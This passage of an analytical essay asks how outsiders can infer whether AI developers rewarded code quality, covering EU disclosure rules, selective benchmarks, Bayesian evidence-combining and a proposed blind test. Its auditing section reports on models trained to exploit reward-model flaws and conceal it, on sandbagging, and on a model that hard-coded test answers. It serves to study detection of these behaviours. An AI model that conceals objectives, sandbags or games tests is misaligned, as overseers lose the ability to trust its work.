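System cards devote little space to training details. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, the section on data and training takes up less than a page. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, points out that companies control what goes into the system cards for their own systems. Because leading developers disclose so little about their post-training goals, the lack of any mention of readable code is very weak evidence that a developer didn't reward it.

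### What European law makes public

The EU's AI Act entitles regulators to more information than it does the public. Article 53 requires a company that offers a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra is one of these summaries, so it describes data sources and not rewards.

The same article requires the company to keep technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office or to national authorities when they ask. Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents, which include the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. An explicit reward for readable code would fall under the last item.

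The public has no right to see this documentation, and Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets. Companies that build products on the model receive separate documents about its capabilities and limits. Annex XII, which lists the contents of those documents, covers training data but not what the model optimises for.

European regulators may therefore be able to find out whether a developer used a code-quality reward, but customers can't. Regulators have to request the documentation, though, and a developer might describe its aims as broadly as "helpfulness and programming ability". To test claim 2, that code quality was an explicit reward, a regulator would probably need to ask about it directly.

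### The developers' case for secrecy

Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. A reward can take months of experiments to design but very little time to copy, especially if it is a rubric in plain English. A company that published its reward designs would be funding its competitors' research. Wan and colleagues similarly point out that companies may keep their computing resources secret because they see them as a competitive advantage.

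Publishing exact criteria could also make them less useful. A published rubric may end up in the training data of later models, which could then learn to satisfy its wording without writing better code. Cognition says it has not released the FrontierCode tasks because of this kind of contamination.

Some secrecy has more to do with law and safety than with rewards. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and report that Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding some information. Describing a quality reward could involve data that a company would rather not discuss, for example if its reward model learned from customers' accepted and rejected edits.

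Knowing the wording of a rubric or the weight of a reward could save a competitor a lot of work. A plain statement that reinforcement learning included a readability score would save it very little, because Cursor and Cognition have already published similar statements. Commercial secrecy is therefore a good reason to withhold the form and weight of a reward (claims 3 and 4), but a poor one to withhold its existence (claim 2).

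The wide range of scores in the index also suggests that companies have some choice in how much they disclose. IBM scored 95 and earned every available point for disclosing how it built its model. Unlike OpenAI, it sells mainly to businesses and publishes its model's weights, so its example doesn't prove that frontier companies could be as open with little commercial loss. Security may be less of an obstacle to disclosure than companies suggest. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues believe companies can share this information with little or no loss of security.

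### Which benchmarks developers print

Developers decide which test results to publish, even though these results seem more objective than claims about training. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) found that developers scored highly on disclosures that make a model easier and more appealing for customers to use, including information about its capabilities. In 2025, 12 of the 13 companies published capability results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to reproduce them.

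Choosing among results can create an improvement where none exists. Suppose a new model's code is no better than its predecessor's, and a developer runs five quality benchmarks. If each score is equally likely to rise or fall by chance, the probability that at least one rises is:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

Real benchmarks overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the developer could usually still find a good result to publish. An outsider should therefore give more weight to a benchmark the developer has reported for several releases in a row than to one that first appears with a good result.

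Developers may also train towards the tests they publish. None of the 13 companies disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test data, so outsiders can't rule this out. A developer that built its own rubrics in the style of FrontierCode and used them in reinforcement learning would still be using a code-quality reward, which would make claim 2 true. But the gains might be limited to the criteria in those rubrics, and the model's code might be no easier to maintain in a customer's repository.

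### Sonar's interest in finding faults

Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. Sarkar, a marketing manager there, wrote many of its posts on new models. In *The intelligence paradox*, he reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote worse code than Opus 4.5, then recommends four SonarQube products for checking it.

The figures come from an automatic checker that applies the same rules to every model, so this commercial interest probably affects the counts less than the choice of what to emphasise. For example, Sarkar reports a 21% rise in issues per thousand lines, although issues per task rose by only about 7%. Sarkar also reports a decline in the pass rate that is well within the test's uncertainty.

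The most alarming figure in the post is a 336% increase in critical bugs, from 11 to 48 per million lines. Each model wrote fewer than a million lines in Sonar's test, so these rates correspond to about 7 critical bugs for Opus 4.5 and 27 for Opus 4.6 across more than 4,400 tasks. The increase may well be real, but a few similar programs with the same mistake could account for much of it.

Marketing material also often contains small presentation errors. For example, the table in the post shows issues per thousand lines as percentages, so 18.33 issues appears as "18.33%".

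Sonar gains little from reporting that a model's code has become cleaner, so its finding that Opus 5 left 45% fewer unused-code smells per line than Opus 4.8 deserves more trust than a finding of an equally large change for the worse. Sonar's commercial interest probably slants its posts on every release in the same way, which makes comparisons between releases more reliable than its general message that AI code needs checking.

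### Cognition's several roles

Cognition's interests are more complicated. It runs FrontierCode and publishes the scores, but it also trains its own models and sells Devin, which can run on other companies' models. Its researchers manually reviewed every task, so the benchmark partly reflects their idea of good code. Cognition also used code-quality rubrics to train SWE-1.5. If those rubrics reflect similar preferences, Cognition's models could have an advantage on FrontierCode even without seeing any of its tasks.

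The launch results don't look like an attempt by Cognition to promote its own models, since Claude Opus 4.8 came first on all three sets of tasks. The low scores may still help Cognition commercially. They suggest that even the best models struggle to write code a maintainer would accept, which gives customers a reason to pay for an agent and services built around a model.

Cognition also calls FrontierCode the "strongest available signal" of a model's ability to write maintainable code, but it describes one of the benchmark's main statistics in two ways. In one place, it says FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives (bad solutions that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro. In another, it says FrontierCode has 81% fewer misclassifications, which would also include good solutions that fail, than other leading benchmarks. The same number is unlikely to be right for both. Because the tasks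 are private, outsiders can't work out which claim is correct or check whether the rubrics match what the maintainers wanted.

Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but Cognition is also opening the evaluation to all model developers, and a developer can adapt to a test without seeing its questions. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, and each version's score has a standard error of 2 points. If it releases the version with the highest score, that score will be about 3 points too high on average. If the versions do differ in quality, choosing this way could improve the released model's code without a quality score in the reward. An outsider who saw the improvement would have evidence that the developer selected for code quality, but couldn't conclude that it used a code-quality reward.

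## Combining the evidence into a stated confidence

An outsider who has read the documents, measured the code and tested a model on unseen repositories will usually have only several weak pieces of evidence. They can use Bayes' rule to combine these into one probability. This requires writing down every assumption as a number, so a reader who doubts the answer can find the number they disagree with.

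### The calculation

The rule is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

final odds = starting odds × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

Take claim 2, that a developer explicitly rewarded code quality, for an imaginary model. The outsider starts at even odds, or 1. The developer advertises cleaner code, which has a likelihood ratio of 1.29. The model's style has also become tidier since the previous release (1.5), and in a paired-repository test it adds docstrings even where the project has none (2.5). All these ratios are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. The result is:

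1 × 1.29 × 1.5 × 2.5 ≈ 4.84, and 4.84 / 5.84 ≈ 83%

Multiplying the ratios assumes that, once we know whether the claim is true, one piece of evidence doesn't make another more likely. This assumption is doubtful for the style shift and the held-out result, since fine-tuning examples full of docstrings could cause both. Suppose the style shift appears in 60% of models with a reward and 40% without, and the held-out result in 50% and 20%. If the two are independent, both appear in 30% of rewarded models and 8% of the others, a ratio of 3.75. But if every model with the held-out result also shows the style shift, both appear in 50% of rewarded models and 20% of the others, and the ratio is only 2.5. The style shift then adds no evidence beyond the held-out result, and the final probability falls to 76%.

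The starting probability matters more than this correction:

| Starting probability | Treating the evidence as independent | Allowing for a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 26% |
| 25% | 62% | 52% |
| 50% | 83% | 76% |
| 75% | 94% | 91% |
| 90% | 98% | 97% |

There is no good source for the starting probability. Cursor, Cognition and Cosine have described rewards for code quality, and the two coding stages of *Rufus-Air* had none, but companies that publish their recipes are not a random sample. Anything from 25% to 75% seems defensible for claim 2. An outsider should therefore publish the combined ratio (here 4.84 or 3.2) along with the probability, so that readers can apply the ratio to their own starting probability.

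The ratios are uncertain too. If the ratio is between 1.1 and 1.5 for the advertisement, 1 and 2 for the style shift, and 1.5 and 4 for the held-out result, then starting from even odds, the final probability could be anywhere from 62% to 92%. Reporting only "83%" would imply much more precision than the evidence supports.

### Evidence found by searching

A ratio also depends on how the outsider found the evidence. Suppose a particular style measure clearly shifts in half of models with a reward and in 5% of models without one. If the outsider chose that measure in advance, a shift in it has a ratio of 10. An outsider who checks 20 unrelated measures and reports any that shift will find at least one in 81% of models with a reward and 64% of models without one, so the ratio falls to about 1.3.

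*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) introduces JANUS, a check for this problem. It looks for the kinds of question on which a language model makes the most errors. It starts with a fixed list of properties, such as whether the input is long, and shuffles the labels to see how large a difference chance can produce. A pattern must then reappear in held-out examples. On two public benchmarks, another method found groups of questions with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed none of the patterns it tested.

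The same idea works for comparing releases. A program randomly swaps the labels "old" and "new" within each task, recalculates every style measure and records the largest change in standard errors. After a thousand repeats, the outsider knows how large the biggest change would be by chance. A change measured with the true labels should exceed 95% of those values and reappear on fresh tasks before it gets a ratio much above 1.

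### Auditing experiments with a known answer

The best way to judge this kind of inference is to try it on models whose training is known. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score chatbots, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). The team that failed could use the model only through an API, without its weights or training data, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). People outside a frontier company usually have the same limited access.

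Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the training method most clearly in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, first training it on documents describing 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as rewarding film recommendations or unnecessary decimal places. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases, and finally trained it not to admit this. The model also exploited biases they had left out of the reward training. Simple black-box methods, which use only the model's outputs, failed to reveal the objective.

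A user could notice an odd habit, such as a chatbot repeatedly recommending films, without guessing that the chatbot had learned it because a flawed scorer rewarded it. Similarly, a rise in code comments need not reveal the training behind it.

*AuditBench* tests this on a larger scale, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours. An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses. With ordinary chat access, one of the ten was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generates many varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. An earlier agent, in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but in different models.

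Several results are relevant to style. The investigator reliably found flattery and self-promotion, which appear in ordinary replies, but it did worse when it had to interpret what it saw. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The investigator received summaries describing this habit but misread it as sycophancy. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. A tool that reads a model's internal activity pointed to programming-contest formats, but the investigator still asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour.

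The investigator's success also depended on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Averaged across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. A success rate measured on models trained one way may therefore be a poor predictor for models trained another way.

### False alarms

Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behavior to find, and an auditor who makes nine wrong guesses isn't penalized if the tenth is right. An outsider studying a frontier model, however, has to consider that the developer may not have used a code-quality reward at all.

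The UK AI Security Institute built that possibility into an experiment on sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave investigators five models. Two were sandbagging and three were harmless, and some had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. The investigators first worked without training the models, then received permission to train them. These were their probabilities that each model was sandbagging:

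| Model | Sandbagging? | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly at first and two after training. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability they gave and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Zero is perfect, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The investigators scored 0.63 at first and 0.45 after training, both worse than if they had answered 50% every time.

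The rules may partly explain this, since a clear win required at least 90% confidence on every sandbagger. Taylor and colleagues think the investigators probably exaggerated their confidence. The models' makers were also trying to fool the investigators, which a developer with an ordinary style reward has little reason to do. But the false alarms are still a warning. The investigators were 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging, although it was a small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing.

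Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, got a much higher detection rate on a simpler problem. They planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict outcomes after a stroke, and added eight clean models. GPT-6 Astra could only send in patient data and read the predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that a program could check failed the check set in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

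Query access was enough here because each flaw was a property of the predictions, and Astra did not have to explain why a model had it. Measuring comment density is a similar task, and a careful outsider should be able to do it well. Deciding whether a reward raised the density is harder, and Liu and Yang's result gives no reason to be optimistic about that.

Goyal and colleagues found a similar division when they varied access, data and computing power together. More queries and a larger analysis model did more than access to a small classifier's internals to improve estimates of how differently it treated two groups. Internal access was decisive, however, for detecting whether a developer had swapped the classifier's real answers for others. By analogy, extra samples should help an outsider measure a style but may not help much in explaining it.

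### A style reward that came to light

OpenAI's "goblin" episode is a rare case in which the public learned why a frontier company's model changed style. Users noticed that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar in tone. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

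An outsider could have found that clue by switching the personality on and off, but that test would not have shown whether the instruction to be playful or the reward for playfulness was responsible. OpenAI separated the two explanations with data that customers don't have. It compared outputs for the same tasks during reinforcement learning and found that the personality reward tended to score answers mentioning goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instruction.

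Someone who correctly guessed that a reward was responsible for the goblins could easily have named the wrong reward. OpenAI meant to reward a playful personality, not goblins, but creature metaphors happened to score well. Likewise, if a model starts writing more comments, the developer may have rewarded something else that tends to come with comments.

Style rewards are in some ways easier to study than the planted objectives, because code style appears in ordinary output and there is no sign that developers train models to conceal it. But most auditing experiments test what a model does, not which part of training caused it, so their success rates are better evidence about detecting a tidy style than about claim 2. The goblin case involved an actual reward, but OpenAI solved it with internal access.

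### A blind test for outsiders

Nobody has yet measured how well outsiders can identify code-quality rewards. A blind test could do so with small open models, like those Robeyns and Aitchison trained. An organising team would use six recipes:

| Recipe | Quality affected training (claim 1) | Explicit quality reward (claim 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Test reward only | No | No |
| Test reward and a penalty on all output tokens | No | No |
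| Fine-tuning on tidy examples, then a test reward | Yes | No |
| Test reward and a static-analysis score | Yes | Yes |
| Test reward and a reward model trained on readability preferences | Yes | Yes |
| Test reward and a rubric grader | Yes | Yes |

The recipes without a quality reward matter as much as the others, since they include the causes an outsider is most likely to mistake for one. The test would run as follows:

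1. The organisers train about 120 models from several base models, and a program assigns the recipes at random. The outsiders don't know how many models have a quality reward.
2. Before the outsiders start, the organisers fix the scoring rules and deposit the list of recipes with a third party, much as Liu and Yang committed their answer key in advance.
3. The organisers check whether each reward had an effect.
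4. The outsiders receive samples from each finished model and from an earlier "release" trained with a different recipe. They give a probability for claims 1 and 2, and guess the form of any reward.
5. They repeat the exercise with the reference model, and then with the weights, to show how much each kind of access helps.

The third step is necessary because training doesn't always produce the intended behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) ran a preregistered check on 13 *AuditBench* models, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its intended behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. The organisers of the blind test should keep models with weak effects and report them separately, because some frontier rewards may also have weak effects.

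The Brier score would encourage the outsiders to state their real beliefs, since exaggerating worsens their expected score. Calibration, which is whether events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, must be checked separately. The test needs so many models because it takes about 62 answers of 80% to estimate the true rate behind them to within 10 points.

The test would also replace guessed ratios with measured ones. Suppose unwanted docstrings appear in 45 of 60 models trained with a quality reward and 18 of 60 trained without one. The ratio is then 2.5, with a 95% interval of about 1.7 to 3.8.

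The human experts should be compared with simple methods. In Liu and Yang's study, a script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) found that having a language model describe the differences between two models worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, which identify interpretable features. If a script that counts Pylint findings predicts the rewards as accurately as the experts do, the experts' judgement does not improve the predictions.

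A good score would not apply fully to frontier models, which go through more stages of training and have more causes of tidy code. A bad score would be more useful, because outsiders who can't identify the reward when there are only six recipes have little reason to trust their conclusions about a frontier model's undisclosed reward.

### A scale of verdicts

Until someone runs such a test, a verbal scale is a more honest way to state confidence than an exact percentage. The thresholds below are a matter of choice, and each verdict applies to one claim about one model or group of models.

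| Verdict | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Stated by the developer | The developer describes the reward in a document about that model |
| Strongly supported | A combined ratio of at least 27, from at least two kinds of evidence with no obvious shared cause |
| Suggestive | A combined ratio from 3 to 27, or a higher one from a single kind of evidence |
| Undetermined | A combined ratio between 1/3 and 3 |

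A ratio of 27 raises a starting probability from 25% to 90%, and a ratio of 3 raises one from 50% to 75%. A ratio below 1/3 would be evidence against the claim, and the same scale would apply to the opposite claim. The evidence about the imaginary model earlier in this section is suggestive with or without the shared cause. The label "stated by the developer" records where the information came from and doesn't guarantee that it is true.

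We rate the claim that OpenAI rewarded codex-1 for matching reviewers' preferences as "stated by the developer", based on the sentence about human style and PR preferences in OpenAI's system card. Sequoia Capital's summary of the interview with Wang also lists "mergeable code" among the things the model had to learn, but it isn't independent evidence. If we start from even odds and assume OpenAI's sentence is ten times as likely with such a reward as without one, the probability that the reward existed is 91%. The evidence doesn't establish the reward's form or weight. We would change the rating if OpenAI corrected the card, or if training records showed that codex-1 learned style only from examples and that its reward depended on tests alone.

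**The evidence that OpenAI rewarded later Codex models for maintainability is suggestive for GPT-5-Codex and undetermined for its successors.** OpenAI repeated the codex-1 sentence for GPT-5-Codex, so it has again stated a reward for style and PR preferences. A reward for maintainability is a narrower claim. The rejections in METR's study show that reviewers care about maintainability, but a model can match their formatting and PR descriptions without writing code that is easier to change. A ratio of about 3 for the sentence seems reasonable, which only just reaches the threshold for "suggestive".

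For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI claims better refactors and migrations, which a reward for passing tests could also produce. Sonar's figures are mixed, and they cover the general GPT-5 models, not the Codex versions. If OpenAI stated that it scored maintainability during a model's reinforcement learning, that would settle the question for that model. Without such a statement, the most useful evidence would be a blind review by maintainers of patches that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex wrote in the same harness. If they rejected far fewer of the Codex model's working patches for poor quality, the verdict would rise to suggestive.

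**The evidence doesn't settle whether Anthropic rewarded Claude Opus 5 for comments or smaller functions.** In Sonar's tests, Opus 5 wrote many more comments than Opus 4.8 and slightly shorter functions, but its longer output and greater capability could explain much of both differences. Anthropic hasn't described a reward for either property. Starting from even odds, likelihood ratios of about 1.5 for comments and 1.2 for smaller functions would put the probability of a reward at 60% and 55%, respectively.

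The two properties need separate verdicts, because a rubric could include one and not the other. The verdict on comments would become suggestive if Opus 5 still wrote many more comments than 4.8 when solution length and amount of reasoning were equal, and if it also added comments to unseen projects that had none while following those projects' quotation-mark style. If the difference disappeared once length and reasoning were equal, length or effort would be the better explanation. The test for functions would be whether Opus 5 splits code into more functions than 4.8 does in projects that favour long ones.

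**Some frontier developer rewards static-analysis scores: undetermined.** This claim needs only one developer to be doing it, so it can be probable even when it is improbable for each company. If six developers each had an independent 15% chance, the probability that at least one used such a reward would be:

1 − 0.85⁶ ≈ 62%

With a 5% chance each, the chance of at least one would be 26%, and with 30% each, it would be 88%. These results depend almost entirely on the starting assumption. A high starting probability is reasonable because static analysis takes little compute, and Robeyns, Yao and Kadam have shown that it works as a reward in smaller models. But there is little evidence from frontier models. Most models in SWE-CI beat human code on Pylint, but imitation could explain that. Cursor has described rewards for style but hasn't said what scores it.

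If one developer said it had used a checker's score, the verdict would change to "stated by the developer." It could change to "suggestive" if one checker found far fewer problems in a new model's code, including under rules that human programmers usually ignore, while the code stayed just as complex and code in other languages did not improve. Ruling the claim out would require reliable information about every frontier developer's rewards, which only the companies, or regulators who asked each of them, could provide.
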